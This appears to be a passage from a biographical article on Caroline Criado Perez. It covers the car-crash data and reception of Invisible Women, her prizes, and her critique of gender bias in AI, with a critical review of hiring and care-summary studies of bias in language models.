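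The 17 per cent figure for deaths is more outdated. It matches a 2013 NHTSA estimate that covered about 50 years of vehicle models. Noh, Atwood and colleagues noted in *Female Crash Fatality Risk Relative to Males for Similar Physical Impacts* (2022) that 78 per cent of those vehicles had no airbags. They updated the estimate using crashes that killed the driver, the front passenger or both. Women's extra risk of death was 18.3 per cent in vehicles from model years 1960 to 2009, but 6.3 per cent (plus or minus 5.4 points) in those from 2010 to 2020. For models from 2015 onwards, it was 2.9 per cent, with a margin of error too wide to show whether there was a real gap.

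Abrams and Bass (2024), in *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes*, still found that women from their twenties to their forties were about 20 per cent more likely to die than men of the same age in matched crashes. But their data goes back to 1975, so it includes many old cars. The book's death figure fairly summarised past risk when Criado Perez published it, but it is a poor guide to the risk in a new car.

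### Crash-test dummies

Criado Perez's explanation depends heavily on crash test dummies. The first ones were developed in US Air Force research into aircraft safety, ejection systems and parachutes, when few women were flying. Jermakian (2022), in *Improving safety for women requires more than a female crash test dummy*, explained that today's standard frontal dummies descend directly from them. This good example of the male default also shows how a sensible choice in one setting can become a bad one when carried over to another.

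Regulators have used female crash-test dummies for years. NHTSA added them to its frontal and side crash standards in updates between the mid-1990s and early 2010s. In Europe, a United Nations regulation specifies one for the front passenger seat in a frontal test, according to the German insurers' accident researchers, UDV. But the usual female dummy represents a very small woman, at the 5th percentile. As of September 2022, IIHS put an average-sized male dummy in the driver's seat in all its frontal ratings tests. In *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, Svensson (2026) wrote that the average man still represents the average adult in regulatory and consumer tests.

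Jermakian doubted that putting a female dummy in the driver's seat would be much more than symbolic. The average American woman now weighs about the same as the male dummy, and Jermakian thought a smaller one was unlikely to reveal anything new about the leg and foot injuries that women suffer more often. She preferred computer models of many different bodies, along with automatic braking and speed limiters to make other people's vehicles less dangerous. UDV had found in 2013 that German women drivers benefited more than men from safety improvements, even though frontal tests then used only the average male dummy.

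The evidence on whiplash is more favourable to Criado Perez. Svensson's study tested an average female and an average male dummy in rear impacts at 16 km/h, using two car seats that had protected men and women differently in real crashes. The dummies moved noticeably differently, so testing with one could not replace testing with the other. The study used only two seats, but the result supports her point about rear collisions.

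### What the critics said

Most reviewers praised *Invisible Women*, and few disputed that data on women is often missing. Carol Tavris observed in Skeptical Inquirer that the book's theory was not new, since feminist scholars keep rediscovering what Simone de Beauvoir wrote in 1949. Criado Perez says the same in her preface and quotes Beauvoir, but she sees people's heavy reliance on data as new.

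Prospect's reviewer wanted more analysis of why the gap exists (*In a world designed for men, it's women who lose*, 2019). Criado Perez had anticipated this, writing that she had no access to anyone's innermost thoughts, that private motives were largely irrelevant, and that readers should ask whether the pattern could be "just one big coincidence". That is a reasonable answer about motives, but motives are not the only causes. The Air Force's choice of dummy and the funders' rejection of the sildenafil trial had different causes and probably need different remedies.

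Another weakness in her appeal to the pattern is that she chose the examples. Anyone who searches medicine, transport, technology and politics for cases where missing data harms women will find plenty, but such a search can't show how typical they are or how often bad data harms men.

Her referencing drew more specific complaints. The paperback has about 70 pages of endnotes, but Aimee Cunningham noted in Science News that Criado Perez sometimes cites news articles, which may have misreported the results of studies, instead of the studies themselves. Another reviewer, excerpted by Book Marks, wondered whether she could have checked the quality of so much research. She evidently felt pressure to be accurate, since the headline of her interview with Penguin (2020) quotes her: "I couldn't get a single detail wrong".

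In *Data bias*, a review that the World Economic Forum republished, Karen Boyle, a professor of feminist media studies at the University of Strathclyde, admired *Invisible Women* but noticed that many of its endnotes give a web link without naming the researchers. Criado Perez complains in her chapter on meritocracy that academics cite women less than men, and Boyle argued that leaving so many researchers unnamed risked adding to the problem.

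On class, Joanna Williams (2019), in *Down with feelgood feminist victimhood*, accused Criado Perez of appropriating the oppression of non-Western women to benefit a "privileged feminist elite". The science journalist Angela Saini, who praised the book in the Guardian, remarked that the world it describes seems designed for the average white working man and the average white housewife. In the preface, Criado Perez answers the charge that she neglects race and class. She says that data on women of colour, disabled women and working-class women is "practically non-existent", because published figures usually cover "women" and "ethnic minorities" separately, and that she included it where she could find it.

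This is a good answer as far as statistics go. But Criado Perez also counts experience as data, and she could have collected more of it herself, as she did for *Do It Like a Woman*.

Her treatment of sex and gender leaves a similar gap, since the preface does not discuss trans people. She defines sex as the biological characteristics that make someone male or female, "XX and XY", and gender as the social meanings people attach to them. She chose the term "gender data gap" because she thinks those social meanings, not women's bodies, are the reason researchers leave women out. Her objection to pooled data seems to apply to trans people too, since a study that counts them among women or men without recording that they are trans can't show whether their results differ.

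Saini raised the most difficult problem for the book, that people may have the data and not act on it. She called this a "don't-give-a-damn gap" and was more worried by it than by a lack of data. The crash research supports her. In 2011, Bose and colleagues called for safety designs tailored to women, but 15 years later crash tests still used the average man to represent the average adult.

### Prizes, sales and policy

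*Invisible Women* won three prizes in 2019: the Royal Society Science Book Prize, the Financial Times and McKinsey Business Book of the Year Award, and the Books Are My Bag Readers' Choice Award. It has sold a million copies in its British editions alone and has been translated into 38 languages, according to Penguin's *Caroline Criado Perez*. In 2025 Criado Perez won the first Unwin Award, for authors whose work has made a contribution to the world, according to her website.

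The effect of *Invisible Women* on policy is harder to establish. Several reviewers said that policymakers should read it, and Criado Perez told Penguin, her publisher, that powerful people had written to her about it, but she was reluctant to name them. The clearest example, also reported by Penguin, is in Scotland, where Nicola Sturgeon, then first minister, set up a working group on sex and gender data after the book came out. The timing alone doesn't prove that the book was the reason.

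## Views on algorithms and AI, and work since 2019

Since *Invisible Women* came out, Criado Perez has applied its argument to artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems learn patterns from examples, called *training data*, and later apply those patterns. She argues that if most of the examples come from men, a system will work less well for women and may widen the gap between the sexes instead of just repeating it.

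Caroline Criado Perez advertises her talk on AI with two examples from *Invisible Women*, software that screens CVs and software that recognises speech. An algorithm can learn to rank women lower from the records of a company that mostly hired men for technical jobs, and a voice assistant may understand men better because its developers used too many recordings of men. Amazon abandoned an experimental CV-screening tool in 2018 after internal audits found gender bias (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, *Who Gets the Callback?*, 2025).

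She presents these as the same problem, but they need different remedies. More recordings of women would probably improve the voice assistant, but adding records from the same company wouldn't improve the hiring algorithm, because the records are accurate and the problem is the decisions they describe.

In a January 2024 interview, *Q&A with Mississippi Today*, Criado Perez said that machine learning doesn't just reflect people's biases but "amplifies them". She had given an example in a keynote at the 2020 AI for Good summit, according to *Bridging the AI gender gap*, published by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. In one set of photographs, cooking was over 33 per cent more likely to involve women than men, and software trained on the set widened that difference to 68 per cent.

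If women are the cooks in 60 of every 100 kitchen pictures, and the software often can't tell who is cooking, it will be right most often by guessing "woman" whenever a picture is unclear. A 60 per cent majority in the data then becomes 100 per cent of its guesses about unclear pictures. Google later replaced "man" and "woman" with "person" in its image-labelling tool, which removes the wrong labels but adds no data about women.

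Most of her examples come from medicine. She told Mississippi Today about a paper on predicting heart attacks that used a dataset about 70 per cent male, mixed men and women together and never mentioned sex. In the 2020 keynote she also criticised a heart-attack algorithm because the paper didn't mention diabetes or smoking, which raise the risk more for women. *Computer says no*, a 2022 episode of her Tortoise Media podcast, was about whether AI was making healthcare worse for women.

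She sees a role for AI in medicine. Her talk page mentions AI that helps to diagnose heart attacks in women, spot breast cancer and design safer seat belts. She told Mississippi Today that AI excites her when researchers use it on problems nobody else is addressing, and that the pitfalls come from using it to do the same things faster. She had spoken to a woman who was developing a system to identify victims of domestic violence from their injuries, potentially years before they needed a shelter. The system could help people whom busy doctors never ask about abuse, though a careless alert could endanger a patient if an abusive partner saw it.

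Her keynote, interview and talk page focus on bias, data and transparency rather than wider AI risks such as people losing control of very powerful systems.

### What an average can hide

A developer could overlook the fault she describes by reporting only an overall error rate. Suppose a developer tests a model on the records of 1,000 people who had heart attacks, 800 of them men and 200 women. The model misses 10 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women, which is 80 men and 60 women. The developer reports that it missed 140 people, or 14 per cent. Nobody could tell from that figure that the model was three times as likely to miss a woman's heart attack as a man's. Sex-disaggregated testing would reveal the difference, and would need no new patients as long as the records included their sex.

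The average can even improve when a change harms women. If a new version missed 8 per cent of the men and 37 per cent of the women, it would miss 64 men and 74 women, or 138 people in all. The overall miss rate would fall to 13.8 per cent, and the developer might well release the new version as an improvement.

Testing on equal numbers of men and women wouldn't reveal the problem either. The original model would miss 20 per cent of a group of 500 men and 500 women, a combined figure that doesn't show the difference between them.

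Medical researchers often include women in studies without reporting the results by sex. In *No sex please, we're researchers* (2026), Criado Perez discussed an analysis of 574 papers from 2017 to 2024 on research funded by the US National Institutes of Health, which had told researchers a decade earlier to take sex into account. Sixty-one per cent of the papers included both sexes, but only 44 per cent of those, or about 27 per cent of the whole sample, reported their results by sex. About a third of the single-sex studies had a good reason to include only one sex, because their topics were specific to it.

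She also cited a 2020 study of 720 papers in nine biological disciplines. Since 2009, the share of papers that included both sexes had risen in all nine disciplines, but the share that analysed results by sex had not changed in eight of them. This looks more like Saini's "don't-give-a-damn gap" than a lack of data, because the researchers included women or female animals but didn't check whether the results differed by sex.

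In the analysis of American papers, 58 per cent of those with women as both first and last author analysed data by sex, compared with 39 per cent of those with a male lead author. Criado Perez sees this kind of result as a reason to have more women in research. The result supports her view, although women may also be more likely to choose subjects in which sex obviously matters.

### Job advertisements and care records

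Her talk page cites two studies from 2025 as evidence that AI is already biased against women. In the one on hiring, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi gave 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government website to six language models that anyone can download. For each advertisement, they asked the model which of two equally qualified candidates to interview, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X". They repeated the test with the names in reverse order.

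| Model | Women chosen, original order | Women chosen, order reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 87.3% | 99.2% |
| Llama 3 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| Granite | 61.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.0% | 41.1% |
| Qwen | 17.3% | 19.6% |
| Ministral | 1.4% | 99.9% |

Criado Perez's page says that women were less likely than men to be recommended. The study's abstract similarly says that most models tend to favour men. But three of the six models favoured women in both versions of the test, and only two favoured men in both. Ministral almost never chose the woman in one version and almost always chose her in the other, which suggests that it was responding mainly to the order of the names.

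The results on pay and occupation fit her argument better. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted each model so that it chose women for half the jobs, and then compared the jobs. With most models, the women's jobs still paid less, by between about 9 per cent (Llama 3.1) and about 57 per cent (Ministral). With Llama 3, they paid about 16 per cent more. Llama 3.1 was also more likely to choose women for jobs that involved typing or flexible hours, and men for jobs that involved advanced coding, night shifts or frequent travel.

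The design isolates the effect of sex because the candidates differ in nothing else. But in ordinary recruitment, an employer would give the model two CVs whose differences might matter much more than "Mr." or "Ms.".

The other study concerned care for older people. Social workers write long notes about their clients, and language models can summarise them to save time. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used real notes on 617 people from one London local authority. Rickman copied each note, changing only the person's gender, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith", and had four models summarise both versions at several lengths. The needs in each pair were identical, so any consistent difference between the summaries would come from the model.

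Summaries by Google's Gemma focused more on men's physical and mental health, described men's conditions more directly, and played down women's needs more often. Summaries by Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference in sentiment, themes or word choice. Rickman warned that women could receive less help if summaries understate their needs, because councils allocate care according to need. The study examined only the summaries, not the care people received.

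Criado Perez's page describes this too broadly, as a finding that "AI tools used by English councils downplay women's health issues". The notes came from a council, but Rickman chose and ran the models, and the two newer ones gave opposite results. Llama 3's result suggests that councils can avoid this fault by testing models before they buy one.

Rickman's method also can't detect the kind of error in the heart-attack example. It tests whether a model treats cases differently when they differ only in gender. If women's symptoms differ from men's, a model could treat every "Mr Smith" and "Mrs Smith" alike and still miss more heart attacks in women. Rickman also left out notes that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, because changing the pronouns would have changed the situation. That was sensible, but it excluded some of the subjects that most concern Criado Perez.

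Other research suggests that Gemma is not an exception. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (2025), a systematic review, covers 16 studies that tested for gender bias, 15 of which found it. In one, GPT-3.5 wrote recommendation letters that described men as assertive and independent more often than women. But the studies covered many models and tasks, and a biased letter is weak evidence about how well a model diagnoses illness. The models in Criado Perez's two studies are also small and date from 2024 or earlier, so their exact figures are a poor guide to the models employers and councils can buy in late 2026.

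### What better data would not fix

Criado Perez's talk page says that AI "can only ever be as good as the data we feed it". Even if that is true, balanced data doesn't guarantee a fair system, because fairness also depends on what the developer asks the system to predict and how people use it.

In the invented heart-attack model, suppose doctors had failed to diagnose another 50 women who had heart attacks. The records would list them as healthy, so the model would learn to classify women with their symptoms as healthy, and the test would count each of those answers as correct. The real miss rate for women would be 110 out of 250, or 44 per cent, but the sex-disaggregated figure would still be 30 per cent. The developer meant to predict heart attacks, but the model would predict diagnoses. Adding more women from the same hospitals would repeat the mistake.

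This difficulty is realistic by her own account, since Tortoise Media introduced her podcast episode by saying that women's heart attacks are "already systematically underdiagnosed". Hiring has a similar problem, because a company wants to know who would do the job well, but its records show whom it hired and promoted.

The Indian job advertisements show how much a model's choices can depend on how it is used, even when its training data stays the same. About 2 per cent of the advertisements asked for a man or a woman. Llama 3.1 chose a man for 87 per cent of the jobs that asked for one and a woman for 90 per cent of those that asked for a woman. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also told the model to adopt different personalities. It chose women 11 per cent of the time when told to be disagreeable, and more than 95 per cent of the time when told to be open to new experiences.

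Criado Perez wants diverse teams as well as larger datasets. In her 2020 keynote she argued that such teams are more likely to notice what is missing. She pointed out that Apple's health app, launched in 2014, let users track their copper intake but not their periods. A team member who wanted to track her periods might have fixed that omission, which more data about existing users wouldn't have done.

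She also called for a public right to know what data underlies company and government decisions that affect people's lives. This would help outsiders find datasets that are 70 per cent male. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found, by testing the finished model, that Ministral reversed its choices when two names were swapped, which a right to know about the data would not have revealed. A right to see test results, reported separately for women and men, would be a useful addition to her proposal.

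### The newsletter, talks and honours

Criado Perez now does much of her writing in her newsletter, which she describes as "keeping up with the gender data gap...and whatever else takes my fancy". It had 65,000 subscribers by August 2026, according to her website, and moved from Substack to beehiiv that October. In *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?*, Criado Perez (2026) welcomed readers to the new site and its community area, where she hoped they would talk about books.

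Criado Perez writes regularly about medical research, and now about technology too. In April 2025 she wrote that she had no interest in "ChatGPT's parasitic poetry", an objection to AI unrelated to missing data. That November, in an issue on filtered images and perfected faces, she described herself as stuck in a "tech dystopia". In January 2026, under a headline about "a majestic AI Gift-Horse", she announced an unlikely ally in her campaign to change how economists measure gross domestic product. In November 2026 she asked whether period trackers do more harm than good, and looked for one that wasn't "creepy". Period trackers are an awkward case for her because they collect data about women's bodies that researchers have lacked, but women may have good reasons to keep that data from companies.

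Criado Perez also raises money through her newsletter. In early 2026 its readers gave £1,000 to ENDO1000, a research project on endometriosis, which was enough to pay for one woman to take part.

Criado Perez gives talks to companies, including eBay and J.P. Morgan. On 7 March 2026 she gave the University of Edinburgh's International Women's Day lecture. She said that ten years earlier politicians and chief executives had queued up to wear feminist T-shirts, but now governments were cutting or closing ministries for women's rights and companies had stopped pretending to care about equality. She drew hope from the history of women in medicine, because women had come through backlash before.

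In 2020 Finland gave her its Hän Honour for her contributions to inclusivity. The honour is named after *hän*, the Finnish pronoun for both "he" and "she", and Criado Perez became a feminist after reading about the generic "he". Three British universities, Lincoln, Westminster and the Open University, have given her honorary doctorates. In 2025 she won the Unwin Award, which recognises the work of authors early in their careers rather than a particular book.

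### The updated edition and Barren

Caroline Criado Perez says on her author page that she is working on an updated version of *Invisible Women*. An obvious figure to revise is the outdated one for women's extra risk of dying in a car crash, which she repeated in her 2020 keynote.

Her next book is *Barren*, which she announced to subscribers on 3 November 2026. She said it was about "what we get wrong when we talk about the fertility crisis", a term often used for falling birth rates. It seems to have grown out of a project she described in January 2024, when she told Mississippi Today that she was writing about women's reproductive journey and how little scientists know about it. She planned to use Mississippi as a case study.

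The writing took a long time. In January 2025 she reported finishing a 20,000-word first draft of one section, which she had been working on since July 2024. By September 2025 she was joining the draft sections together, and in June 2026 she joked that she might be editing forever.

Her research for the book went beyond medicine. In the June newsletter she discussed a survey of 1,000 women aged 18 to 34 about "tradwives", women who promote a life of housework and obedience to a husband. The young women were more attracted by the criticism of modern working life than by the obedience, which did not particularly appeal to most of them. Young men shared their dissatisfaction with work. Criado Perez was relieved, and agreed with them about work, but warned that a woman without the means to support herself is in a precarious position.
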